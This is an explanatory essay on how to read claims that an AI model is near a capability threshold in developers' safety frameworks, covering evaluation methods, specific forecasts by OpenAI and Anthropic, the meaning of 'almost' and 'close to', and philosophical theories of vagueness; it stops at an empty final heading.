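# How to read claims that an AI model is close to a dangerous capability threshold

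## What is a capability threshold, and who decides whether a model has crossed it?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help someone with modest scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model can do this, the developer commits to having certain protections working before releasing it. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a framework based on such thresholds. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed one.

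Developers also make near-threshold statements, which are weaker claims in which they describe a model as close to a threshold or decline to rule out that it has crossed one. In 2026, for example, Anthropic told prospective investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its policy (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). How much a reader can learn from such a statement depends first on what the threshold is.

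### Four meanings of "threshold"

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Some laws rely on one because a developer can count the computation before anyone has tested the model. It is a crude guide to danger, since it can miss a small model that is dangerous and include a large one that is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems with less computation than people had believed necessary.

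A risk threshold limits the harm itself, by setting how likely a harm of a given size may be. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement".

Capability thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on harm and thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Testers can examine what a model can do more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm, and ability is a better sign of harm than computation is. But capability thresholds don't account for the context in which a model is used. The same ability may do more damage in a model that anyone can download than in one whose use the developer monitors.

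OpenAI sets a score for its automated tests in advance and calls that score an "indicative threshold". Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that scores above this mark may have reached the capability threshold, but the score alone is not enough to decide whether it has.

These kinds overlap in practice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk, because it is probability times magnitude. To judge whether a model has reached this level, an assessor has to estimate both what help the model can give and what people would do with it.

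### From a threat model to a safeguard

Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets formal thresholds for a danger only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, it can measure the relevant abilities, people could not already cause the outcome with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these conditions but persuasion does not. It keeps nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings.

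The developer next writes a capability threshold based on the threat model. Google DeepMind describes the aim as finding the main paths to severe harm, then writing down the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one.

Testing the weapons thresholds directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so developers use substitute tests called proxy evaluations. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model gives useful information at each, such as advice on troubleshooting laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools itself, for example to order precursor materials online.

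The result of any such test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that refuses dangerous questions looks harmless until someone trains the refusals away. OpenAI therefore tests a version with almost no refusals, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It still regards a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because a test shows only what the testers got the model to do, and weak elicitation always makes the model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind is less worried about this when assessing whether a model can automate AI research, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into that than its own staff do. In that area, it may also consider how much its models have sped up its own work.

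Many of the tests try to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person could do without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a trial in which one group works with the model and another works without it. In an invented example, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools and 25% complete it with the model, so the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. If the figures in another model's trial were 1% and 4%, the uplift would be 3 points, but a factor of 4. Two assessors with the same data can therefore disagree about which model helps more if one compares percentage points and the other compares factors.

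Experts judge whether the test results show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports its results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, and admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

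OpenAI's panel makes a recommendation, its leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and on what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it rests heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway. Google DeepMind leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. Outside experts may advise all three companies, and Anthropic promises a published outside review in some circumstances, but none of the frameworks gives outsiders authority over the decision.

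A company can also decide that a threshold has been met based on models it has not yet built. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model fell short of the same threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. Zinner observes that both can be true. Anthropic's policy allows this because one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress that it can plausibly trace to automated research.

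Safeguards are the last step. OpenAI has two levels in each category, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level must also have safeguards against the associated harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### One threshold, word by word

OpenAI defines its High level for biology and chemistry in a single sentence that leaves much open. A model reaches this level if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background".

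Some of these words are vague, meaning they have borderline cases and no agreed cutoff. Others name a dimension, one of several ways a model must be capable to cross the threshold, and a few do both.

| Words | Vague? | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "can provide" | Partly: no success rate | None |
| "meaningful" | Yes: no amount | Size of the help |
| "counterfactual", against 2021 tools | Hardly | None; it sets the baseline |
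| "novice" | Yes: "basic" has no edge | Skill of the person helped |
| "enables them to create" | Partly | How much of the work the help covers |
| "known" | Hardly | Novelty of the weapon |
| "biological or chemical" | No | Field; either one is enough |
| "threats" | Yes: no minimum severity | Severity of the weapon |

The judgment depends most on what counts as "meaningful." Someone who knew the exact result of the invented trial could still be unsure whether 15 points is meaningful, and more data of the same kind would not help.

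"Counterfactual" is fairly exact once the baseline is fixed, but companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares with 2021, so a model's help counts even if a novice could now get the same help from another company's model. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, mentions a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A trial designed around one of these baselines does not measure how much a model helps relative to another.

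OpenAI's phrase "enables them to create" covers every stage from idea to finished agent, and a model may be strong at one stage and weak at the next. The phrase doesn't cover deployment. Anthropic's nearest equivalent requires that a model significantly help people with a basic background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model could plausibly reach OpenAI's level and fall short of Anthropic's, though headline writers would call both the bioweapons threshold.

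The threshold is worded with "or", so ability in chemistry alone would be enough to cross it. But OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, so a model unusually strong in chemistry could cross the threshold without the main tests detecting it.

### The three frameworks and their current versions

Anthropic published the first of the three policies on September 19, 2023. It paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists May 17, 2024 as the date of Google DeepMind's first version. Other companies copied the form. An undated tally in *Common Elements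 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies with policies of this type.

The latest known version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Crossing a threshold now has less binding consequences for Anthropic than it did in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

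The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, however much they contribute. Statements from March and August 2026 that a model is near the threshold therefore refer to somewhat different thresholds.

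The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is probably still version 2, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. No replacement appears to have come out since. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, placed OpenAI's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

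The latest known version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. It added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe.

### Why nearness matters

The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against severe risks may take substantial resources and lead time to build before a model's release. For example, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had forced the delay.

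A developer that tests its models at intervals needs earlier warning than one that tests continuously. Suppose it needs three months to build a safeguard and tests every six months. The last test that leaves enough time may fall as much as nine months before a model crosses the threshold, so the developer must start building the safeguard on the basis of that test. If it waits for proof of crossing, it will have to stop work or continue without the safeguard.

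For this reason, the frameworks set out steps for when a model is only close to a threshold. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. It also extends its extra precautions during development to models it forecasts will become Critical. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it "will imminently develop" a model past its automated research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

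None of the three gives a general figure for how close a model must be to a threshold to count as near it. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It asked instead for an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

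## What might "close to crossing" mean?

The frameworks give no general figure for nearness, so "close to crossing" can mean at least six things. It may mean that the model needs only a little more capability, that there is a sizeable chance it has already crossed, or that a crossing will come soon. It may also mean that the model is a borderline case, that it meets most of several conditions, or that the same model would cross if testers brought out more of its ability.

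### Six readings of one test result

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 32 hours. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate (here 50%), measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Testers measure the newest model's time horizon at 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 43 hours. The time horizon of the developer's best model has been doubling every four months.

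| Meaning of "close" | True if | False if | The invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The shortfall is smaller than a stated size | The shortfall is larger | One doubling short |
| Sizeable chance of having crossed | The probability, given the evidence, is above a stated level | The probability is lower | About 8% |
| Crossing soon | A model crosses by a stated date | The date passes without a crossing | Four months away on trend |
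| Borderline case | People who know all the relevant facts still find no clear answer | The wording clearly applies, or clearly doesn't | No, because the threshold is an exact number |
| Most conditions met | The model meets most of the conditions but not all | It meets few of them, or all | Not applicable, because there is only one condition |
| Better elicitation would do it | Better prompts, tools or training take this model over the line | The best efforts leave it short | Unknown until someone tries |

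A gap of one doubling can look large or small depending on the scale. The model has half the time horizon needed to cross the threshold, which sounds far off, but the developer has been doubling its models' time horizon every four months. Someone who calls the gap small hasn't made a testable claim until they give a unit and a size.

The 8% comes from the 95% interval around the 16-hour estimate. The ends of the interval are a factor of about 2.7 below and above the estimate, which fits a log-normal error, meaning one that follows a bell curve once the hours are converted to logarithms. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors each way, so one standard error is about 0.50 in natural logarithms. The threshold is twice the estimate, which puts it 0.69 higher in natural logarithms, or 1.38 standard errors. About 8% of a bell curve lies above that point.

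This calculation assumes that the testers have no other information about the model and that the interval covers every source of error. Real intervals often leave some out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a product that browses the web and runs code, warns that its intervals reflect random variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow when a test has few problems.

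A less precise test can make a model look closer to the threshold on the "chance" reading. If the interval ran from 2 to 128 hours, the chance that the invented model had already crossed would be about 26%. If it ran from 13 to 20 hours, the chance would be practically zero. The estimated gap is one doubling either way. So a reader who hears only that a model may have crossed can't tell how much of that chance comes from the model's ability and how much from the test's imprecision.

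The "soon" reading concerns a series of models. A finished model's time horizon won't grow over the next four months, but its successor may have a longer one. The four-month forecast is also very imprecise. If the true time horizon is 6 hours, the developer is almost ten months from the threshold on the same trend, and if it is 43 hours, the developer passed the threshold about seven weeks ago. If progress slowed to one doubling every two years, few people would call the crossing imminent, even though the gap and the 8% would stay the same.

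In a borderline case, a vague term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when the relevant facts are known. The invented threshold is too exact to have borderline cases. Suppose it had instead required a model to complete "several days" of work. A model with a time horizon of exactly 24 hours could do three eight-hour working days, and two people who accepted that measurement could still disagree about whether three is several. Philosophers disagree about whether such a question has a hidden answer.

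The "most conditions" reading applies only to thresholds with more than one requirement. OpenAI concluded from past cyberattacks that severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the earlier coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High level in cybersecurity because it wasn't consistent enough. Someone could call that model close because it lacked only one of the three, but the number of missing conditions doesn't show how hard they are to meet. Consistency was apparently not very hard to reach in this case, since GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on OpenAI's consistency test and its successor, which passed, scored 90%.

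Better elicitation could move the invented model past the threshold with no new training. If a customer gave it better supporting software and its time horizon rose to 35 hours, the four-month forecast would no longer matter.

Giving a model part of the answer is different from eliciting what it can already do. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, a model had to reverse-engineer a program, find its weakness and use it to break into a server. OpenAI found that earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. This shows that the models couldn't work out the addresses alone, and it is no evidence that they could have done so with better prompting.

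### What "almost" and "close to" commit a speaker to

Some of these readings fit certain words better than others. Linguists divide the meaning of "almost" into two parts. If someone says that a cat weighs almost 20 pounds, listeners understand that its weight is near 20 pounds (the proximal part) but not 20 pounds (the polar part). Linguists have long disagreed about how "almost" conveys the polar part.

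Sadock (1981), in *Almost*, treated the implication of failure as an inference that listeners draw. On his account, "Bill almost swam the English Channel" means only that he swam it in some possible world not very different from ours. Listeners conclude that he failed because a speaker who knew he had succeeded would have made the stronger claim. But speakers can usually cancel inferences like this. A speaker can naturally say that Bill ate some of the cake, and in fact all of it, but as Penka points out in *Almost There*, it is odd to say that Bill almost swam the Channel, and in fact did swim it.

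Penka therefore defines "almost p" as requiring that p is false and that some alternative close to p on a scale is true. With a margin of 10%, "almost 100 people died" means that between 90 and 99 did. She leaves open whether "p is false" is part of the literal meaning or something speakers presuppose or imply.

*Not Nearly Synonymous* (Pozzan and Schweitzer, 2008) summarises Rick Nouwen's account, which keeps Sadock's possible worlds but measures the distance to them in steps. If a long-jumper needs 6 metres to qualify, a jump of 5.9 metres almost qualifies, because a few small changes would have been enough, but a jump of 2 metres doesn't. Nouwen also observed that the polar part stays in the background. Someone who says "fortunately, almost all my friends attended my wedding" is pleased about the friends who came, not about the few who missed it. Horn's *Almost forever* proposes a compromise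 in which "almost" entails that the thing didn't happen, though the speaker doesn't assert it.

This dispute makes little practical difference to a reader of safety documents. On all four accounts, someone told that a model has "almost crossed" a threshold will conclude that it is near the threshold but hasn't crossed it.

"Close to" is weaker than "almost". The number 103 is close to 100 but isn't almost 100. Similarly, a developer can naturally say that a model is close to the threshold and may already be past it, while "has almost crossed and may already be past it" sounds like a contradiction. Listeners will still usually assume that a model described as close to a threshold is below it, because they expect a developer that knew of a crossing to say so.

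"Cannot rule out" means that the developer hasn't established whether the model has crossed the threshold. It doesn't imply that the model is close, since a developer that had never tested the model couldn't rule out a crossing either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level 25 days later, but the August statement would still have been true if further tests had cleared the model.

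A speaker who thinks there is an 8% chance that a model has crossed a threshold shouldn't say that it has "almost crossed", because that implies it hasn't. "Almost" is also hard to apply to vague thresholds. Penka notes that English speakers say "almost half" and "almost all" but not "almost many" or "almost several", and explains that vague quantities have no exact place on a scale, so it isn't clear what counts as close to them. OpenAI's biology threshold, which refers to "meaningful" help for a novice, seems to have the same problem.

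Words like "almost" and "close" also affect what people conclude. Van Gerrevink and de Hoop's *On the Optimal Use of Almost and Barely in Argumentation* gives the example of a football striker who almost scored. He failed, but a fan can still offer the near miss as evidence that he is a good striker. Similarly, a developer that calls a model almost dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards is saying that it doesn't need them yet, but listeners may still conclude that the model is powerful or that the company should act now.

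### OpenAI's June 2025 forecast about biology

Two OpenAI statements can be scored on the "soon" reading. In the first, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), the company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High level in biology. It gave no date and said that current models such as o3 were still below that level. The Axios headline, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), was stronger than OpenAI's post, which didn't contain the word "imminent".

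Twenty-nine days later, on July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. If "reach High" means "receive the High designation", the forecast came true quickly. But OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution, without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and it repeated that wording for GPT-5 the following month. So the forecast was right about when stronger safeguards would arrive, but nobody has shown whether it was right about the capability.

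The test results don't show a clear jump between o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On questions about correcting laboratory protocols, it beat every earlier model but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on literature searches, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5.

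OpenAI explained that small steps had added up. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that a series of minor increases could together move a model across. This is close to the borderline reading, because no single step clearly crossed the threshold. The seven experts who tried the model for OpenAI also had mixed views. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's errors, they thought, could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person.

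More than a year later, OpenAI said that in June 2025 its models "approached" the High threshold in biology. That is a claim about how capable its models were at the time, whereas in the original post OpenAI had made a forecast about later models.

### Sam Altman's January 2026 forecast about cybersecurity

OpenAI's statements about cybersecurity became stronger over two months. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was therefore planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". That statement describes only how the company was planning, so no later test result could make it false.

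OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a forecast in a post on X on January 23, 2026. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he promised a month of launches for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, beginning the next week, and said the company was "going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon". The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* took this to mean that the launches themselves would reach High. Altman's wording was less specific, but a month is a fair deadline for judging his forecast.

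OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex 13 days later, on February 5, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company's launches. So on the "soon" reading, Altman was right about the designation. But he also made a stronger claim, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the system card published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had capabilities at that level, and that it was taking a precautionary approach because it could not rule them out.

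The evidence supports the more cautious wording. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's pass marks on all three of its main cyber tests, but OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts worked. One of the two routes to High also specifies hardened targets, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences such targets have.

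The model's results were less impressive in outside testing by Irregular, a security company. It solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. On a separate group of network attack challenges, it succeeded 86% of the time, while the older GPT-5.2-Thinking, which Irregular ran with different supporting software, succeeded 100% of the time. Because both the model and the software differed, it is unclear which caused the gap, or whether better elicitation would have raised the newer model's score.

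Neither forecast was hard for OpenAI to get right. The company decides which models to designate as High, and by its own account it runs these tests while a model is still in training, so Altman had probably seen early results for GPT-5.3-Codex when he wrote his post. The biology forecast would also have been hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI could have designated no model as High until 2027 and still said that the models it meant were upcoming.

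## If the threshold is vague, is there a fact about whether a model has crossed it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. To pass, a model must be able to "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to acquire and use such a weapon. Anthropic may have been unsure because it knew too little about what the model could do. But it could also know exactly how much the model helps and still be unsure whether that help is significant. Philosophers disagree about whether any fact would remain unknown in that case.

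### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and ignorance

An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Significantly help" could mean statistically detectable help or a lot of help. A large enough trial might find that a model raises novices' success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be statistically significant but make almost no practical difference. Anthropic clearly means a lot of help, but "a lot" is still vague because it has no exact lower limit. A drafter can remove an ordinary ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but probably nobody had an exact amount in mind for "a lot". This difference remains even if vagueness is classed as a form of ambiguity, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* does on the grounds that each vague expression corresponds to many meanings that are more precise.

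A term can cover many different things without being vague. Botanists and software engineers can both have the kind of undergraduate degree that Anthropic gives as its example of a basic technical background, though their chances in a laboratory would be very different. That example is general but not especially vague, because a university can usually confirm whether someone has such a degree. "Basic technical background" is both general and vague, because it isn't clear whether it includes someone who left a chemistry course after two years.

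A good enough method of investigation would end plain ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes cases that are unclear only relative to one method of inquiry from absolute borderline cases, which stay unclear whatever anyone finds out. One of its examples is whether a person who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him, which no fact about the man's anatomy would settle.

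Anthropic's doubts about CB-1 probably involve both ignorance and vagueness. The company ran only automated tests of Opus 5's biological abilities, not trials with people using the model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, far above the expert average of 0.221, but nobody can work out from this how many novices would succeed with the model's help. Anthropic could find out by running a trial, but the result wouldn't settle whether the improvement counted as significant.

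### The sorites paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) credits the Greek philosopher Eubulides with a puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either.

The same argument works for dangerous capabilities. Imagine a series of models numbered from 0 to 500. Model 0 gives novices no help making a weapon. Each later model raises their success rate by a tenth of a percentage point more than the model before it, so Model 500 raises it by 50 points.

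1. Model 0 doesn't significantly help novices.
2. If a model doesn't significantly help novices, the next model doesn't either.
3. Therefore, Model 500 doesn't significantly help novices.

The conclusion is absurd, and the same reasoning also works in reverse. Model 500 significantly helps novices, and taking away a tenth of a point surely can't change that, so repeating that step leads to the conclusion that Model 0 significantly helps them too.

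The obvious premise to reject is line 2, the small-step premise. But if it is false, some model must not significantly help while the next one, a tenth of a point better, does. That is hard to believe when "significantly" is such a loose word. Åkerman (2012) observed in *Contextualist Theories of Vagueness* that none of the attempted solutions had won general acceptance.

### Four theories of what has gone wrong

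Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, accept the hard-to-believe result that some model, perhaps Model 147, doesn't significantly help and the next one, Model 148, does. They think the way people use the word "significantly" fixes the line, but nobody can know all the details of that use or how they determine the line. Williamson adds that knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error, so we can know that a model significantly helps only if slightly weaker models do too. Model 147 doesn't, so someone who said that Model 148 had crossed the line would be right only by luck. On this theory, there is always a fact about whether a model has crossed, and a model is "close to crossing" if it is a little below a line that nobody can locate.

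Critics reply that usage is too loose to fix such an exact line. People asked about a borderline case neither agree nor disagree that the word applies, so nothing in their behaviour puts the line at Model 147 rather than Model 146. Williamson answers that no theory lets anyone calculate meanings from usage. He adds that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical, because a statement is false if it fails to be true, so a statement is false where usage is evenly balanced. If he is right, every model for which usage is evenly balanced is below the threshold. A cautious developer would usually want to treat such a model as if it were above, so even an epistemicist needs a separate rule for doubtful cases.

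Supervaluationists think that no hidden line exists because nobody has decided exactly what "significantly" means. Fine (1975) gave the theory its classic form in *Vagueness, truth and logic*. People could make the word exact in many acceptable ways, for example by drawing the line anywhere from 10 points to 30. On this view, a statement is true if it is true for every acceptable line, false if it is false for every one, and otherwise neither. It is true that Model 350 has crossed and false that Model 50 has. There is no fact about whether Model 200 has crossed, because it is above some acceptable lines and below others. Someone who calls a model "close to crossing" could mean that it is in this middle region or just below it.

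Fine wanted a theory that preserves the logical connections between borderline cases. For example, if Model 200 significantly helps, then so does Model 210, because it helps more. This is true wherever we draw the line, even though both models are borderline. The small-step premise is false wherever we draw it, because there is always a last model below the line.

The usual complaint is that supervaluationists must say there is a last model that doesn't significantly help, which sounds like the sharp line they wanted to avoid. They reply that it is true that some model is the last, but not true of any particular model that it is the last. Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, concedes that this is counterintuitive but argues that the theory as a whole still does better than its rivals, while Fine himself has since looked for a different theory.

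Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "this model significantly helps" is wholly false at 10 points, wholly true at 30, and rises evenly in between, so that it is half true of Model 200. Each of the 200 steps from Model 100 to Model 300 makes "this model doesn't significantly help" only 0.005 less true. Each step in the reasoning therefore looks almost perfectly safe, but together they lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. Kenton Machina concludes that the argument is invalid, because he requires the conclusion of a valid argument to be at least as true as its least true premise. Dorothy Edgington counts the argument as valid, but she lets its conclusion fall short of the truth by as much as all its premises do together, and 200 shortfalls of 0.005 add up to 1. On both views, a model is "close to crossing" if it is nearly true that it has crossed,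 as it is of Model 290.

Critics ask why the statement should be exactly 0.95 true of Model 290 rather than 0.94. Such an exact number seems an odd answer to a question about a vague word. Some defenders treat the numbers as a mathematical convenience. Dominic Hyde, for instance, uses infinitely many values in his logic without claiming that truth itself has degrees. Nicholas Smith believes that truth has degrees, but he combines them with ideas from supervaluationism, so that a vague statement can have many acceptable degrees and no single correct one.

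Contextualists think where the line falls depends on the situation. In *Shifting sands*, Fara (2000) analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly greater than the norm", and argues that a difference is significant only relative to someone's interests. CB-1 contains the same word. An extra 5 percentage points might be significant to a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model, since it could never take the model back, but might not be if the developer were deciding whether to let 20 vetted employees use it.

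This helps to explain why the small-step premise seems true. Someone who compares two nearly identical models has little reason to tell them apart, so she treats them as the same for her purposes. There is always a line somewhere, but never between the two models she is comparing. (Because there is always a line, Fara's theory is also a kind of epistemicism.) Stewart Shapiro's version draws on supervaluationism and on the way a conversation develops. In a borderline case, competent speakers may apply the term or withhold it, and what they have already said stands until they take it back. A speaker who judges the models one by one will at some point switch to "significantly helps", and may then withdraw what she said about the last few. For a contextualist, "close to crossing" means close to where the line falls for the purpose at hand. A developer could stop calling an unchanged model close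 because the developer's plans had changed.

An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that all this describes people working through a series of cases, while the paradox is about the series itself. One reply is that the steps in such a series must be too small to matter, and what is too small to matter depends on people. That is a fair defence of bringing in psychology, but it doesn't remove the vagueness, because "significantly" still has no obvious cutoff even for someone whose purposes stay fixed.

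Whichever theory is right, a developer that already knows exactly how much Model 200 helps can't find out whether the model has crossed the threshold by testing it again. The developer can only decide how to treat the model. MacFarlane goes further in *Vagueness as Indecision* and argues that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. His opening example is a new worker at an apple sorting plant who has to put each apple somewhere.

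### A degree of truth is not a probability

Suppose testers know that Model 200 raises novices' success rate by exactly 20 points, and that it is therefore half true that the model has crossed the threshold. They haven't seen the results for a second model, but they know it raises the success rate by either 50 points or nothing, with equal probability. There is a 50% probability that the second model has crossed, and reading its results will settle the matter. The testers already know Model 200's exact effect, so there is no unread result that could settle whether it has crossed.

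A degree of truth of one half also follows different rules from a probability of one half. On the most common degree theories, two statements joined by "and" are only as true as the less true one, so it is half true that Model 200 both has and hasn't crossed. The probability that the other model both has and hasn't crossed is zero. (Edgington's degrees behave like probabilities here and also give zero.) The developer should also prepare differently for the two models, because Model 200 certainly gives a middling amount of help, while the other gives either a great deal or none.

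A percentage can also describe how people use a word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in which the cutoff for "tall" varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man known to be 185 cm tall is then above about 84% of the cutoffs. So if a developer said there was an 84% chance that a model had crossed a vague threshold, a reader would need to ask whether the developer was unsure about the model or about the word.

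### Higher-order vagueness

In the example above, the acceptable lines ran from 10 points to 30, so Model 99 is clearly below the threshold and Model 100 is a borderline case. A sharp line there is no easier to believe than one between Models 147 and 148. "Borderline" is itself vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, and the paradox can start again from the premise that if one model is clearly below the threshold, the next one is too.

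The lack of a sharp line between clear and borderline cases is most awkward for theories that sort statements into true, false and neither, because they replace one sharp boundary with two. Supervaluationists can reply that it is also vague which ways of drawing the line are acceptable, though Williamson argues that they then can't equate truth with truth on every acceptable line. Degree theorists have to identify the last model for which "it has crossed the threshold" is wholly false. Epistemicists can more easily explain the 
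problem by saying that people don't know the exact limits of their own knowledge. R. M. Sainsbury thinks vague words have no boundaries at all. He compares a vague word to a magnetic pole that attracts some cases more strongly than others, rather than to a pigeonhole.

The phrase "close to the threshold" is vague too. A developer might add it as a category to avoid having to give a yes or no answer about borderline models, but some models would then be borderline cases of "close". If the developer starts work on safeguards only once a model is close, it would have to decide about those models too.

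### Judging a model by comparing it with an earlier one

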